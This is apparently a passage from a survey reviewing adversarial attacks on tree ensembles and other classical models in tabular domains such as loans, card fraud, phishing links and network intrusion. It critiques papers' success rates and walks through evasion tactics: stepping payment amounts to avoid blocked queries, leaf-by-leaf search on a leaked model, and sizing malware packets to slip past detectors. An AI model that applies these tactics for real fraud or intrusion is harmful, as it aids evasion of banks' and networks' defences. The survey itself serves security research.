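In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) report an attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on each of five datasets against logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and the tabular foundation model TabPFN. For comparison, they list an earlier black-box attack that fooled a decision tree only 32% of the time on the same credit-card approval data.

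These figures are hard to interpret because the results table omits how much the attack changed the inputs. With a large enough change, any attack can succeed by turning a rejected application into one that deserves approval. In two of the datasets, changing an input can change its correct label. One consists of finished tic-tac-toe boards, labelled by whether X won, and changing a square can change who won. The other records the weights on a balance and which way it tips, and moving a weight can tip it the other way. The model may then be right to change its answer, so a changed label doesn't prove that the attack fooled it. The paper also counts iterations, at most ten for each input, rather than queries, and an iteration can take several queries. The results do support the narrower claim that an attacker without a neural surrogate can change the label a tree model assigns.

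### Scores and explanations

An attacker who sees a score can tell whether he is getting closer to changing the label, even while the label stays the same. Suppose 60 of 101 trees vote "fraud" and a change to the input brings this down to 55. The label is still "fraud", so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell that the change helped, but one who sees the vote knows to keep it. For a two-class model, one score is enough, because the probability of fraud also gives the probability of no fraud.

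*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* also tested an attack of this type, called Cube, which changes a few features at random and keeps the changes that lower the ensemble's confidence in the right answer. On the digits it needed 4 times the smallest possible change, about half what HopSkipJump needed. On breast-cancer records it needed about twice as much as HopSkipJump. Extra information helps only if the attack uses it well. On images, Suya and colleagues also found that an attack they built to use the target's top score mostly did worse than one that used only the label.

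Attacks that use the target's scores are easy to notice. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that these attacks typically start at the bad input and move towards the boundary, so the target rejects every query until the attack succeeds. The researchers also doubt that any security-critical system would return its scores to outsiders.

Explanations of the model's outputs would also help the attacker. Kazoom and colleagues describe their attack as needing only labels, but they choose which features to change using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's output. An attacker who had only labels would need to estimate these values with more queries or on a surrogate. If a bank told customers which features had counted most against a payment, the attacker could get the ranking from the bank's reply. Asking for an explanation would leave at least as much of a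 record as asking for a label, since he would have to submit the payment first.

### A leaked copy of the model

An attacker who has a copy of the trees can search them leaf by leaf. The search in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* works with the leaves that an input reaches, one per tree. These leaves determine the ensemble's output, and all inputs that reach the same leaves form a box in feature space.

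The search starts from any input that fools the ensemble, however far from the original. It checks the neighbouring boxes, whose lists of leaves differ by one, discards those where the ensemble gives the right answer, and moves to the remaining box nearest the original input. It stops when none of the remaining boxes is nearer than the current one. Because it jumps between boxes, it can leave many of the corners where label-only attacks get stuck. For an ensemble of 400 trees trained on digits, it compared about 368 neighbours at each step and finished in about 159 steps.

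On the full set of ten digits, this search took 0.24 seconds per image and found changes about twice as large as the smallest possible, while the exact method took 375 seconds. On the particle-physics data, the search matched the exact method's average change to the precision reported, and took 0.04 seconds instead of 52 minutes. Biggio and Roli had noted that an attacker who knows the learning algorithm might still use a surrogate if attacking the model itself took too much computation. For tree ensembles, searches this fast remove most of that reason to use a surrogate.

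The search leaves no trace on the target either, although stealing the model may have left one. An attacker can gain some of the same advantages without theft if the operator sells the model inside a product. The attacker can buy the product and query it on their own machine as often as they like, even if encryption hides the parameters. The operator will see those queries only if the product reports them.

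### What a query costs

Most research on query attacks counts queries and treats them as equal. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that for security systems they are not, because a query that the system flags as bad can cost the attacker his account. They write the total cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the system flags. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged post costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Nobody has published such an estimate for a bank in the work described here, but a blocked payment may well lead the bank to freeze the account.

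On photographs, the target flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries made by the standard label-only attacks. One cause is binary search, which finds a boundary quickly but lands on the wrong side of it about half the time. Suppose the fraudster wants to know, to the nearest euro, the largest payment between €500 and €600 that the bank will pass, and the bank judges each payment on its own. Binary search takes about seven payments, and the bank blocks about half of them. Going up from €500 one euro at a time may take a hundred payments, but the bank blocks only one. Going up in steps of €10, and then in steps of €1 from the last accepted amount, takes at most about twenty payments, and the bank blocks at most two.

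Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks along these lines and tested one, RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. For a typical image, the original version needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172, while the rebuilt version needed 311, of which the detector flagged 79. Facebook restricts an account after seven violations, so under similar rules the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. For attacks that measure a change by its straight-line distance, however, cutting the flagged queries by a third or a little more took at least 350 times as many queries in total.

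All these tests used neural networks or an image service, not tree ensembles. The label-only attacks need only the target's labels, so the same accounting applies to a tree ensemble, but the numbers may be higher where the attack keeps getting stuck.

Debenedetti and colleagues note that training a surrogate on the target's labels also produces flagged queries, because the attacker has to collect labels for bad inputs as well as good ones. They leave the number of flagged queries to future work, but a rough calculation shows why a surrogate might still reduce the total. Suppose the fraudster trains his surrogate with 800 queries and the bank blocks half of them. Those 400 blocked payments are about as many as he would incur in five direct attacks, at 79 each. If 40% of his altered payments then get through, he incurs an average of 1.5 blocked payments for each further success, instead of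 79. The surrogate therefore reduces his total number of blocked payments if he wants at least six payments to succeed, but increases it if he wants only one. If he has his own labelled data and trains the surrogate on that, he avoids the 400 blocked payments.

A surrogate matters most to an attacker who has no queries, or who has few and expects the operator to notice them. Dyrmishi and colleagues list rate limits, slow replies and detection among the factors that restrict queries in practice. An attacker with unlimited private queries or a leaked ensemble can usually do without a surrogate, though one may still save time. Suya and colleagues took an older query attack that had performed worse than a newer one in published tests, gave it a surrogate to start from, and found that the newer attack was no longer better.

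## How often do attacks built on neural networks succeed against classical models?

On tabular data, the share of inputs that get past a tree ensemble because of the attack ranges from under 5% to about 90%, depending mostly on the dataset and on which network the attacker uses as the surrogate. A researcher who has both the surrogate and the target can measure how often an attack transfers, but an attacker without query access can't do so in advance.

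### Handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues trained five models on the same 50,000 images of handwritten digits: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and nearest neighbours. They built adversarial examples on each model and tested them on the other four. They attacked the neural network and logistic regression using the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, which changes a pixel by up to a quarter of the distance from black to white.

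Depending on the surrogate, the decision tree misclassified 47% to 89% of the altered digits, compared with 1% to 38% for the neural network.

Adversarial examples built on a neural surrogate fooled the decision tree at least 47% of the time, but a neural network wasn't clearly the attacker's best choice of surrogate. Those built on logistic regression, a much simpler model, fooled the tree 87% of the time and the support vector machine 91%.

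Papernot and colleagues also combined the five models' predictions by vote. The vote was wrong on 44% of the digits altered using logistic regression, and on fewer of those altered using any other surrogate, including the neural network. It was right on the other 56% even though these digits usually fooled the tree, the support vector machine and presumably logistic regression itself, which are three of the five models. This is possible because each digit has nine wrong answers. If the three fooled models predict three different digits, the correct answer wins with two votes, from the network and nearest neighbours. A fraud model has only two possible answers, so wrong votes can't split like this, and combining different models by vote would probably protect a bank less well than it protected the digit classifier.

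These rates are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a bank's fraud model. The surrogate and target learned from exactly the same images. The target was a single tree, and the comparison included no random forest or boosted ensemble. It also had no baseline of random changes, although a random step of 0.25 from a black pixel would cross a threshold like the 0.002 one in Demontis and colleagues' forests half the time.

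### Loans, phishing links and patients

Results on tabular data are more relevant to banks. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used three tabular datasets in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. The first holds over a million loan applications with 28 features each. The second describes phishing and legitimate web links by 63 features, and the third describes intensive-care patients by 186 features, with survival as the label. The targets included a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used program for training gradient-boosted trees. The surrogates included seven neural networks: five designs for tabular data (RLN, STG, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME) and two tabular foundation models (TabPFN version 2 and TabICL).

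Each table has rules that a real record must obey. In the loan data, for example, an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. An ordinary gradient attack ignores such rules, so Djilani and colleagues used the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues designed to respect them (*Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, 2023).

On a neural network, CAA begins with up to ten gradient steps. In outline, each step is

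x_next = R(Π(x + η · sign(∇ₓ[Loss(x) − Σ penalty(x)])))

The attack subtracts a penalty from the network's loss for each broken rule, so each step raises the loss while moving towards valid records. For the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total). A record with 11 open accounts and 9 total accounts has a penalty of 2, and the next step tends to lower the open count and raise the total. Π brings the record back inside the perturbation budget, and R repairs what it can, for instance by rounding features that must be whole numbers. The step size η starts large, and the attack halves it when progress stalls.

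If the gradient steps fail on a record, CAA runs a genetic search. The search keeps a population of altered copies of the record and makes new ones by combining and mutating them. It favours copies that lower the model's confidence in the right answer, stay close to the original and break no rules. With Simonetto and colleagues' settings, it makes 100 new copies in each of 100 rounds, so one record takes about 10,000 calls to the model. An attacker who runs the search on a surrogate needs only computing time for these calls.

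The genetic search uses the model's scores but no gradient, so it also works on trees. Djilani and colleagues used it to attack the tree ensembles directly. For the transfer tests, they ran all of CAA on each network, then tested the altered records on the trees.

Both papers set the budget at 0.5, which Simonetto and colleagues measure as a straight-line distance. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can move one feature by half its range, four by a quarter each, or twenty-five by a tenth each, any of which would be a large change to a loan application.

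Djilani and colleagues count only the errors an attacker would want, such as a risky application that the model accepts or a phishing link that it labels legitimate. For the patients, the relevant records are presumably those of people who died. The table shows the percentage of relevant records in each dataset that the tree ensemble still classifies correctly. The last three columns give the best, median and worst results among the seven networks.

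| Target and data | Unaltered | Direct attack | Best network | Median network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, loans | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 (VIME) | 29.1 | 58.5 (STG) |
| XGBoost, links | 97.4 | 16.3 | 46.6 (TabTransformer) | 61.3 | 77.9 (TabNet) |
| XGBoost, patients | 80.4 | 35.7 | 56.7 (TabICL) | 66.5 | 73.2 (STG) |
| Random forest, loans | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 (VIME) | 28.1 | 55.4 (STG) |
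| Random forest, links | 95.9 | 48.3 | 76.3 (RLN) | 80.5 | 87.5 (TabNet) |
| Random forest, patients | 49.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 (TabNet) | 39.6 | 47.2 (STG) |

XGBoost catches 67.9% of the risky loan applications without an attack and 10.2% when VIME is the surrogate. A fair success rate counts only the applications that XGBoost would otherwise have caught. About 85% of those get past it, assuming the changes never expose an application that it would have missed. On the same basis, the best network gets 52% of the phishing links and 29% of the patients past XGBoost. Against the random forest, the figures are 90% for loans, 20% for links and 76% for patients.

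An attacker without query access can't test which network will do best. With the median network, he would get 57% of the loan applications past either ensemble. For links, the figures are 37% against XGBoost and 16% against the forest, and for patients they are 17% and 20%, respectively. These are better estimates of his chances than the headline results, though they still assume he has the right features and good data.

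### When transfer beats the direct attack

On the loan data, the random forest still caught 27.5% of the risky applications after the direct attack, but only 6.5% of those altered using VIME. Two other networks, RLN and TabTransformer, also beat the direct attack. These results are surprising because the direct attacker sees the forest's own scores, while the transfer attacker sees no output from the forest.

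This happened because the direct search didn't find the best changes. Every valid record that CAA built on VIME lay within the same budget and obeyed the same rules, so the direct attacker could have sent it too. A forest's score changes in steps, so many of the altered copies in the population probably receive the same score, and the search has little basis for choosing between them. On VIME, CAA can follow a gradient first.

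The direct attack therefore doesn't give a lower bound on the forest's robust accuracy, and the same is true of the other rows, even where the direct attack did better. The attack's strength depends on how long the search runs. When Djilani and colleagues attacked the two foundation models, raising the number of rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the share that the models caught on the links but made no meaningful difference on the loans.

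XGBoost's results on the loans, 10.2% after transfer and 10.3% after the direct attack, need the same caution. They show only that VIME was as useful as a particular search with 100 rounds, not that it is a perfect stand-in for XGBoost. The result still matters to an attacker because the transfer attack needed no scores from the target, while the direct search needed about 10,000 for each application if it used Simonetto and colleagues' settings.

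### Which network makes a good surrogate?

VIME was the best surrogate against both ensembles on the loan data, but against XGBoost on the link data it did worse than the median network, leaving 72.9% still caught. Even more oddly, the records that TabNet altered in the patient data cut the share that the forest caught from 49.3% to 11.9%, but cut XGBoost's share only from 80.4% to 67.4%, even though both targets are tree ensembles and received the same records.

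One possible reason is that the forest correctly identified barely half of these patients even before the attack. Many of those it did identify may have had scores just above the cut-off, where a small change is enough to reverse the classification. Simonetto and colleagues had earlier compared three surrogate designs on the loan data and found that none was reliably the best for attacking other neural networks.

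STG was worst in four of the six rows. It was also the hardest network to fool on the loans, where it still caught 52.6% of the risky applications under direct attack, down from 66.0% without an attack. In Simonetto and colleagues' version of CAA, a record is restored to its original values if the attack can't use it to fool the network. If Djilani and colleagues followed the same rule, about four fifths of the applications that STG had caught reached XGBoost unaltered, which would help explain why XGBoost still caught most of those it would have caught without an attack.

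The records that CAA managed to alter seem to have transferred reasonably well. STG's detection rate fell by 13.4 percentage points and XGBoost's by 9.4, or 70% as much. With VIME the ratio was 90%, and with TabTransformer it was 60%. Awad and colleagues found that image networks trained to resist attack made better surrogates, and the results for STG don't contradict this. A robust surrogate gives the attacker fewer examples, but they may be better. An attacker who used a larger budget on STG, or kept the failed attempts, might have done much better.

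The TabNet attack on the phishing links is a clearer case of failed transfer. It cut TabNet's own detection rate from 93.4% to 9.1%, but the same records lowered XGBoost's rate by only 19.5 points and the random forest's by only 8.4. An attacker who judged the attack by its effect on TabNet would have greatly overestimated its effect on either classical model.

Djilani and colleagues' results suggest that a neural network is usually a better surrogate for a tree ensemble than another tree ensemble is. XGBoost caught 42.1% of the risky loans when the records were built on the random forest, and the forest caught 39.2% when they were built on XGBoost. The best network beat the other tree ensemble as a surrogate in all six rows of the table, and the median network did so in four. Part of this advantage must come from the attack rather than the surrogate model, because half of CAA can't run on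 trees.

Djilani and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds, and the results against the tree ensembles barely changed, so the attack's random choices do not explain the differences between surrogates. Randomness in training could partly explain them. The five specialised networks came already trained from an earlier benchmark, apparently with one copy of each per dataset, and another VIME trained from a different starting point might transfer better or worse.

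### Surrogates that need no training

The five specialised networks in that benchmark had gone through 100 rounds of tuning. A tabular foundation model needs no such tuning and works as a surrogate as soon as the attacker gives it labelled rows, known as its context.

Tabular foundation models are usually average surrogates. Against XGBoost on the loan data, TabPFN cut the catch rate from 67.9% to 32.7% and TabICL cut it to 36.8%. Both attacks were weaker than the median network's. On the link data, TabPFN was the second-best surrogate against XGBoost but one of the weaker ones against the forest. The foundation models did best on the patient data, where TabICL and TabPFN were the two strongest surrogates against XGBoost and only TabNet beat them against the forest.

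The loan result is better for the attacker than it looks because the attack used so little data. Djilani and colleagues could give the foundation models at most 10,000 rows of context from a dataset of more than a million applications. With about 1% of the data and no training, the attack using TabPFN still made XGBoost miss roughly half of the applications it had previously caught. However, the sample was favourable, because the researchers drew several, with and without rebalancing the classes, and kept the one that gave TabPFN the best results on a separate validation set. An attacker would need spare labelled data to do the same.

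The specialised networks and the tree ensembles came out of one benchmark, with the same training set for each table. That is the most generous assumption about the attacker's data, and Djilani and colleagues relaxed it only in a side experiment where the target was itself a foundation model. There the surrogate was the same model with different rows as context:

| Data and model | Unaltered | Target's exact rows | Other rows from the same training set | A tenth of the target's rows |
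|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFN | 59.6 | 9.2 | 32.6 | 46.0 |
| Loans, TabICL | 59.6 | 10.1 | 27.9 | 43.4 |
| Patients, TabPFN | 70.5 | 30.8 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Patients, TabICL | 75.5 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 50.4 |

When the attacker has the target's exact rows, the surrogate is identical to the target, so that column measures a direct attack. On the loan data, switching to other rows from the same source reduced the attack's effect by 46% with TabPFN and 36% with TabICL, and using a tenth of the target's rows reduced it to about a third or less. The reductions were much smaller on the patient data. Djilani and colleagues write that other rows were more effective than the exact ones on the loan data, but in their own figures the exact rows were more effective. Results also varied widely between samples of rows, with standard deviations of up to 12 points on the loan data.

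If tree ensembles behave similarly, an attacker with his own loan records should expect less than the 85% that the best network achieved against XGBoost. How much less is unclear, because the experiment changed the data but not the kind of model, and an attacker targeting a bank would face both differences.

### A forest that fails while the surrogate holds

The strongest result against a classical model comes from network security. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained three models to classify traffic between internet-connected devices as benign or as one of eleven kinds of attack. Their random forest correctly classified 99.98% of unaltered connections. When they used a neural-network surrogate to alter the connections by up to 0.01 standard deviations per feature, the forest's accuracy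 fell to 26.8%. They call the surrogate a convolutional network, but the layers they describe are fully connected.

This is hard to explain as transfer, because the surrogate misclassified only about 4.5% of the same altered connections, while the forest misclassified about 73.2%. The forest alone therefore misclassified at least 68.7% of them. Gu and colleagues count an example as transferred only if both models misclassify it, so by their definition transfer accounts for at most 4.5% of the connections.

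Stronger attacks on the surrogate made no difference either. Raj and colleagues tried an attack that takes 40 small gradient steps instead of one large one. At the same budget, it tripled the surrogate's error rate to 14.6%, while the forest's accuracy stayed at 26.9%. With ten times the budget, the surrogate's error rate rose to 71.3%, and the forest's accuracy was 28.0%. If the surrogate's gradient had been guiding the attack on the forest, a much more successful attack on the surrogate should have changed the result.

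Almost any small change may have pushed nearly every connection into the same class, which could explain the score at which the forest settled. Benign traffic makes up 26.9% of the test connections, so a forest that called everything benign would score 26.9%. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, would be about 0.114, and Raj and colleagues report between 0.112 and 0.116 for the one-step attacks. However, they also report that the forest's classification of benign traffic failed almost completely, which doesn't fit this explanation.

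The choice of features may explain this. They include each connection's identification number and the time it took place. In a laboratory recording, each kind of attack tends to run in its own time slot, so a forest can get nearly everything right by splitting on the time. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move a connection by about 14 minutes, which could be enough to take it out of its slot. A forest that relied on the time in this way would be useless on the next week's traffic even if nobody attacked it.

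Adding random noise of the same size would test this explanation. Raj and colleagues added such noise to simulate changing network conditions, but their main results don't compare it with the attacks. They list the forest as unsuitable for changing conditions in their recommendations, so the noise may have damaged it too, in which case the attacker didn't need a neural network.

Raj and colleagues conclude that operators should prefer neural networks to forests for intrusion detection, but the neural networks they tested had an advantage only against small changes. Although the forest was fragile, the 40-step attack at the largest budget left the forest and both neural networks with between 28% and 30% accuracy.

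### Advice to loan applicants

*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019) reports a much earlier result. Its goal was to help a bank tell a rejected applicant what would have earned approval, not to attack a model. Moore, Hammerla and Watkins trained a small neural network on 800 of the 1,000 applicants in a German loan dataset. For each applicant, their method follows the network's gradient, changing only the five, seven or ten features with the steepest slopes, and stops as soon as the network's decision flips. It can produce up to ten different suggestions for the same person by skipping the steepest features.

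They then considered a bank that used a random forest instead, and trained one with 100 trees on the same 800 applicants. They tested the suggestions on it, using only applicants for whom the two models had originally made the same decision. Averaged over 100 repetitions, 86.1% of the suggestions also flipped the forest's decision. For 95.2% of the applicants, at least one suggestion worked, which matters if an attacker can apply more than once.

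The high rate is surprising, because the method stops at the network's decision boundary and a forest's boundary could easily lie a little further on. But the researchers didn't limit the size of the changes. One suggestion was that a woman with less than a year in her job should have had four to seven years and bought a used car instead of a new one. A lender has good reason to treat that applicant differently, so the forest may have been right to change its decision. The 86.1% includes both cases where the forest was fooled and cases where it decided sensibly, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

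The dataset is also small, with only 200 applicants left for testing. But the changes look more like what a dishonest applicant might try than a sign step across every feature, because the method changes few features, picks whole categories and never lowers an applicant's age.

### Would random changes have worked as well?

The success rates in these experiments can't be averaged together because the experiments allowed different amounts of change to the input and defined success differently. Papernot and colleagues let every pixel change by up to a quarter of its full range, Djilani and colleagues allowed a straight-line distance of 0.5, Raj and colleagues allowed a hundredth of a standard deviation, and Moore and colleagues allowed as large a change as the attack needed. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful when a risky loan is accepted. Raj and colleagues count any wrong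 class, so an attack succeeds if the forest mistakes a port scan for a ping sweep, even though the operator would still receive an alarm.

A more serious weakness is that none of the four results against trees is compared with the effect of random changes of the same size. Djilani and colleagues include a control, but it uses unaltered records, so it shows only how many risky loans would have been accepted without any change.

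The results allow a rough check of whether any change to the phishing links makes the forest fail. CAA altered most of the links to fool TabNet, and the forest still caught 87.5% of them. Evidently not every change does, though it would help to know how large the changes were. Links altered to fool RLN cut the forest's catch rate to 76.3%, and the extra loss probably reflects something that RLN and the forest have in common.

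There is no such reassurance in the loan data. Records built on every network except STG cut the share of risky applications XGBoost caught to below 37%, and even those built on the random forest cut it to 42.1%. All these models may have learned the same fragile patterns, but the same results would appear if most changes of this size could reverse XGBoost's decisions on this dataset. XGBoost missed nearly a third of the risky applications before anyone altered them, so it may have only narrowly caught many of the others. These transfer rates are the most impressive in the literature described here, and they most need a baseline.

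Researchers who attack tabular models directly already use random noise as a baseline. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested Gaussian noise alongside five gradient attacks on eleven datasets. Their only classical target was logistic regression, and they tested no transfer, so their results don't show how transferred attacks compare with noise on tree models. They do show why the comparison matters. The benchmark defines an attack's success rate as the share of altered records that the model gets wrong. On the particle-physics dataset Higgs, logistic regression classified only 63.7% of unaltered records correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 36%.

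Plain noise would be a slightly unfair baseline for trees, because it changes every feature and violates the dataset's constraints. A closer baseline would take each record that CAA altered, change the same features by the same amounts in random directions, apply the same repairs and test the trees on the result. Records crafted against VIME, a neural network, cut XGBoost's detection rate on the loan data from 67.9% to 10.2%. If the randomized records left that rate near 60%, almost all of the effect would come from the directions the attacker learned from the network. A drop to 20% would mean that training the network had added little.

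## Can the altered input exist outside the dataset?

A fraudster can use a row that fools the bank's tree model only if he can make a payment that produces it. CAA, the attack that Djilani and colleagues used, keeps each record within its table's rules, but a record can obey every rule and still describe something the attacker can't bring about. Some recent attacks have looser limits. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a small neural network learns to imitate the target's scores, and the attack built on it is allowed to change every feature, within a perturbation budget and the range of values seen in the data.

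### From a row back to a real object

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write φ for the software that turns a real object z into a row of features x = φ(z). When the objects are programs, an attacker who wants a particular row usually can't run φ backwards, because many programs may produce the same row, or none may, and no gradient leads from the features back to the code. He has to change the program and see which row comes out.

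"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets four conditions for changing a real object, such as an app, to fool a classifier. The attacker must have a way to make the change. He can add code to a malicious app, but removing code might break it. The altered object must still do what it was designed to do, which researchers can check by running the same tests before and after the change. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive preprocessing, since an operator might strip out unused code before the classifier processes the app.

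All four apply to the fraudster. He can choose the amount and the hour, but the money still has to reach an account he controls, and the payment mustn't look odd to an analyst. If the bank sorts payment times into "day" and "night" before scoring, moving a payment by twenty minutes usually won't change its score.

Meeting these conditions tends to alter other features. To add a function call to an app, the attacker may also have to add the code that supplies its inputs, which adds more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the final row as x + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. Because η doesn't follow the gradient, it can help or hurt the attack. If the attack only just crosses the decision boundary, a small η can move the row back across it.

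They also prove that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack in feature space obeys the limits on real objects. This is enough if the attacker also knows how to produce every allowed δ exactly. That is nearly true of images, where he can set each pixel separately, but not of payments or programs. Because a real attack requires one in feature space, feature-space experiments could rule it out, but only with an exhaustive search. An ordinary attack that fails may have missed a row that works.

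### A row that no connection can produce

Suppose malware sends 24,000 bytes of stolen data in 40 packets of 600 bytes each. A detector records the number of packets, the total bytes and the mean packet length. Its decision trees raise an alarm if the mean length is over 500 bytes or there are more than 50 packets.

The attacker follows his surrogate's gradient, lowers the mean length to 450 bytes and leaves the other two features unchanged. The trees don't flag the resulting row, so a feature-space experiment would count the attack as a success. But 40 packets with a mean length of 450 bytes carry only 18,000 bytes, which leaves out a quarter of the data. To send all of it in packets of at most 450 bytes, he needs 54 packets, and the trees flag that traffic.

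Shortening the packets creates the 14 extra ones. A real attack does exist, because 50 packets of 480 bytes carry all the data and pass both tests. The attacker missed it by treating three linked numbers as independent.

### Changing a few columns of a mixed table

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, built a neural-surrogate attack for tables that mix numbers and categories. They call an altered record x′ valid if

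P(x′ | y) > t and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every immutable feature i

The condition on the left is consistency, which means the record must be more likely than a threshold t among real records with the true label y. A record of a person with 2.5 children fails because that value is impossible. A record with a death year before the birth year also fails, although each year is possible on its own. The condition on the right is feasibility, which means the record must keep any values the attacker can't change, such as a patient's blood type or a customer's past transactions.

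Gradients are also hard to use with categories. If a table stores occupations as 1 for driver, 2 for nurse and 3 for teacher, a slope from 1 to 3 means nothing. Mathov and colleagues therefore train an embedding network, which turns each record into a short list of numbers and places records with the same label close together. They then freeze this network and train a single output layer on top of it, and use the two together as the surrogate.

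The attack picks the changeable feature with the steepest gradient and adjusts it to change the surrogate's prediction, while keeping the record close to the original in the embedding. It then replaces the adjusted value with one the feature can take. If the prediction hasn't changed, the attack adds another feature and repeats the process.

The researchers attacked 500 records from each of three datasets: over 300,000 loan customers, about 91,000 intensive-care patients and about 57,000 Airbnb listings. For the listings, the models predict the logarithm of the price, and the attack succeeds if the prediction is off by more than 0.75. The attacker has the target's training data. The last three columns show what share of the examples that fooled the surrogate also fooled each target.

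| Data | Features (immutable) | Mean number changed | Surrogate fooled | Boosted trees | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 52 (22) | 2.3 | 98.2% | 38.3% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Patients | 126 (81) | 3.5 | 94.4% | 27.0% | 20.4% | 23.6% |
| Listings | 157 (48) | 5.3 | 99.8% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% |

The limits barely reduced the attack's success against the surrogate, even on the patient data, where nearly two thirds of the features were immutable. Most of the drop in success came when the altered inputs were transferred to the trees. One likely reason is that the attack stops as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes, often after altering only one or two features, and the trees may depend on others. When Mathov and colleagues chose which features to alter by their importance in the target's trees, transfer rates rose to between 30% and 61%. An attacker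 who can't see the trees would have to estimate each feature's importance.

Even the lower rates overstate how well the attack would work in practice, for two reasons. First, the attack checks that each value is possible on its own, but not that the values are possible together. Keeping the altered record close to the original in the embedding makes a contradiction, such as a death before a birth, less likely but doesn't rule it out. Second, the attack counts errors in either direction as successes. About 92% of the loan customers are in the larger class, presumably those who repaid. If the 500 attacked records had the same mix, about 460 were reliable customers, and a success on one of them means that the model now predicts a default, which no applicant would want.

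### Does the altered row look normal?

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) address altered records whose values don't fit together. For each feature that depends on others through an unknown formula, such as a clinical code derived from many measurements, they train a regression model on genuine records and use it to supply a matching value whenever the attack changes a record. The method can't handle features that all depend on one another, such as packet count, byte count and mean packet length.

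The experiments compared two query attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, with five versions of a neural-surrogate attack. The targets were a random forest and three kinds of boosted trees. The data described Twitter users labelled as hateful or not, intensive-care patients, and video streams of high or low resolution. The surrogate and the target had both classified every attacked record correctly before it was altered, so the models' existing errors don't inflate the success rates. The table shows the range of these rates across the targets. For the surrogate attacks, an altered record counts as a success if both models misclassified it.

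| Data | Changeable features | Query attacks | Surrogate, random features | Surrogate, important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 109 of 115 | 100% | 3–14% | 20–86% |
| Patients | 45 of 74 | 98–100% | 8–21% | 16–49% |
| Video streams | 9 of 23 | 50–83% | about 50% | about 50% |

An attacker who can change only a few features needs to pick the important ones, and a neural network's gradient may rank them differently from a tree ensemble. The attacker therefore trains a tree ensemble on his own data and ranks the features by their SHAP values. The strongest surrogate attacks on the Twitter users and patients used this ranking to select the features and a neural network to calculate how to change them.

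The 50% score on the video data may be less impressive than it looks. The attacked records were split evenly between the two classes, and all five versions scored exactly 50.0% against the random forest. An attack that caused the model to misclassify every record of one class and none of the other would get the same score. It would be very useful, but only to an attacker who wanted errors in that direction.

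Itzhakev and colleagues assume that the attacker has data from the same source as the target's, but not the target's training data. But they duplicated records of the rarer class before dividing the data between target and surrogate, so copies of the same record could end up in both sets.

To measure how suspicious the successful examples looked, they compared each with genuine records of the class it had been moved into. An isolation forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, caught all of the boundary attack's examples on the Twitter data and at least 95% on the patient data. When the surrogate attack used important features, the detectors caught at most about a quarter of its examples on the Twitter data, under 30% on the patient data and almost none on the video streams. On the Twitter data, the surrogate attacks changed about 7 features and the query attacks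 about 103, which probably explains much of the difference there. The isolation forest also caught only 20% to 30% of HopSkipJump's examples on the patient data.

An altered record can look normal and still be impossible. For example, an anomaly detector may miss a body mass index that is slightly wrong for the patient's height and weight, even though no real patient has those three values. The detection rates are therefore evidence of how plausible the altered records look, but the attacker still needs a way to make the change.

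### What a loan applicant can change

An applicant can easily ask for a smaller loan or state a different purpose, though a smaller loan gives him less money than he wanted. He can also overstate his income, but Itzhakev and colleagues point out that the new figure has to agree with his other financial details. The false income will also change his debt-to-income ratio if the lender computes it, and the lie will be harder to carry off if the lender asks for a payslip.

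A loan applicant can't rewrite their repayment history if the lender gets it from a credit bureau. They could pay off a debt, but that may make them a better risk, in which case the model's prediction should change. The easiest features to attack are those the applicant reports and the lender doesn't check.

Experiments rarely account for how hard these changes would be to make. Mathov and colleagues treat 30 of the 52 loan features as changeable and try to alter as few as possible, so a false loan purpose and a doubled income each count as one change.

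### What a fraudster can change

A card fraudster has more freedom in one respect. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that he creates the payment himself and can choose its values, so he has no original payment to stay close to. A perturbation budget is therefore a poor measure of what he can do. His real limits are the money he gives up and the features he doesn't set, such as the account's age or the customer's usual spending.

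The features the bank computes still change with the attacker's payments. If he splits a €600 payment into three of €200, he lowers the amount of each payment but raises the number of payments that day. If the bank also divides each amount by the customer's average payment, that ratio changes with the amount, whether or not his surrogate includes it.

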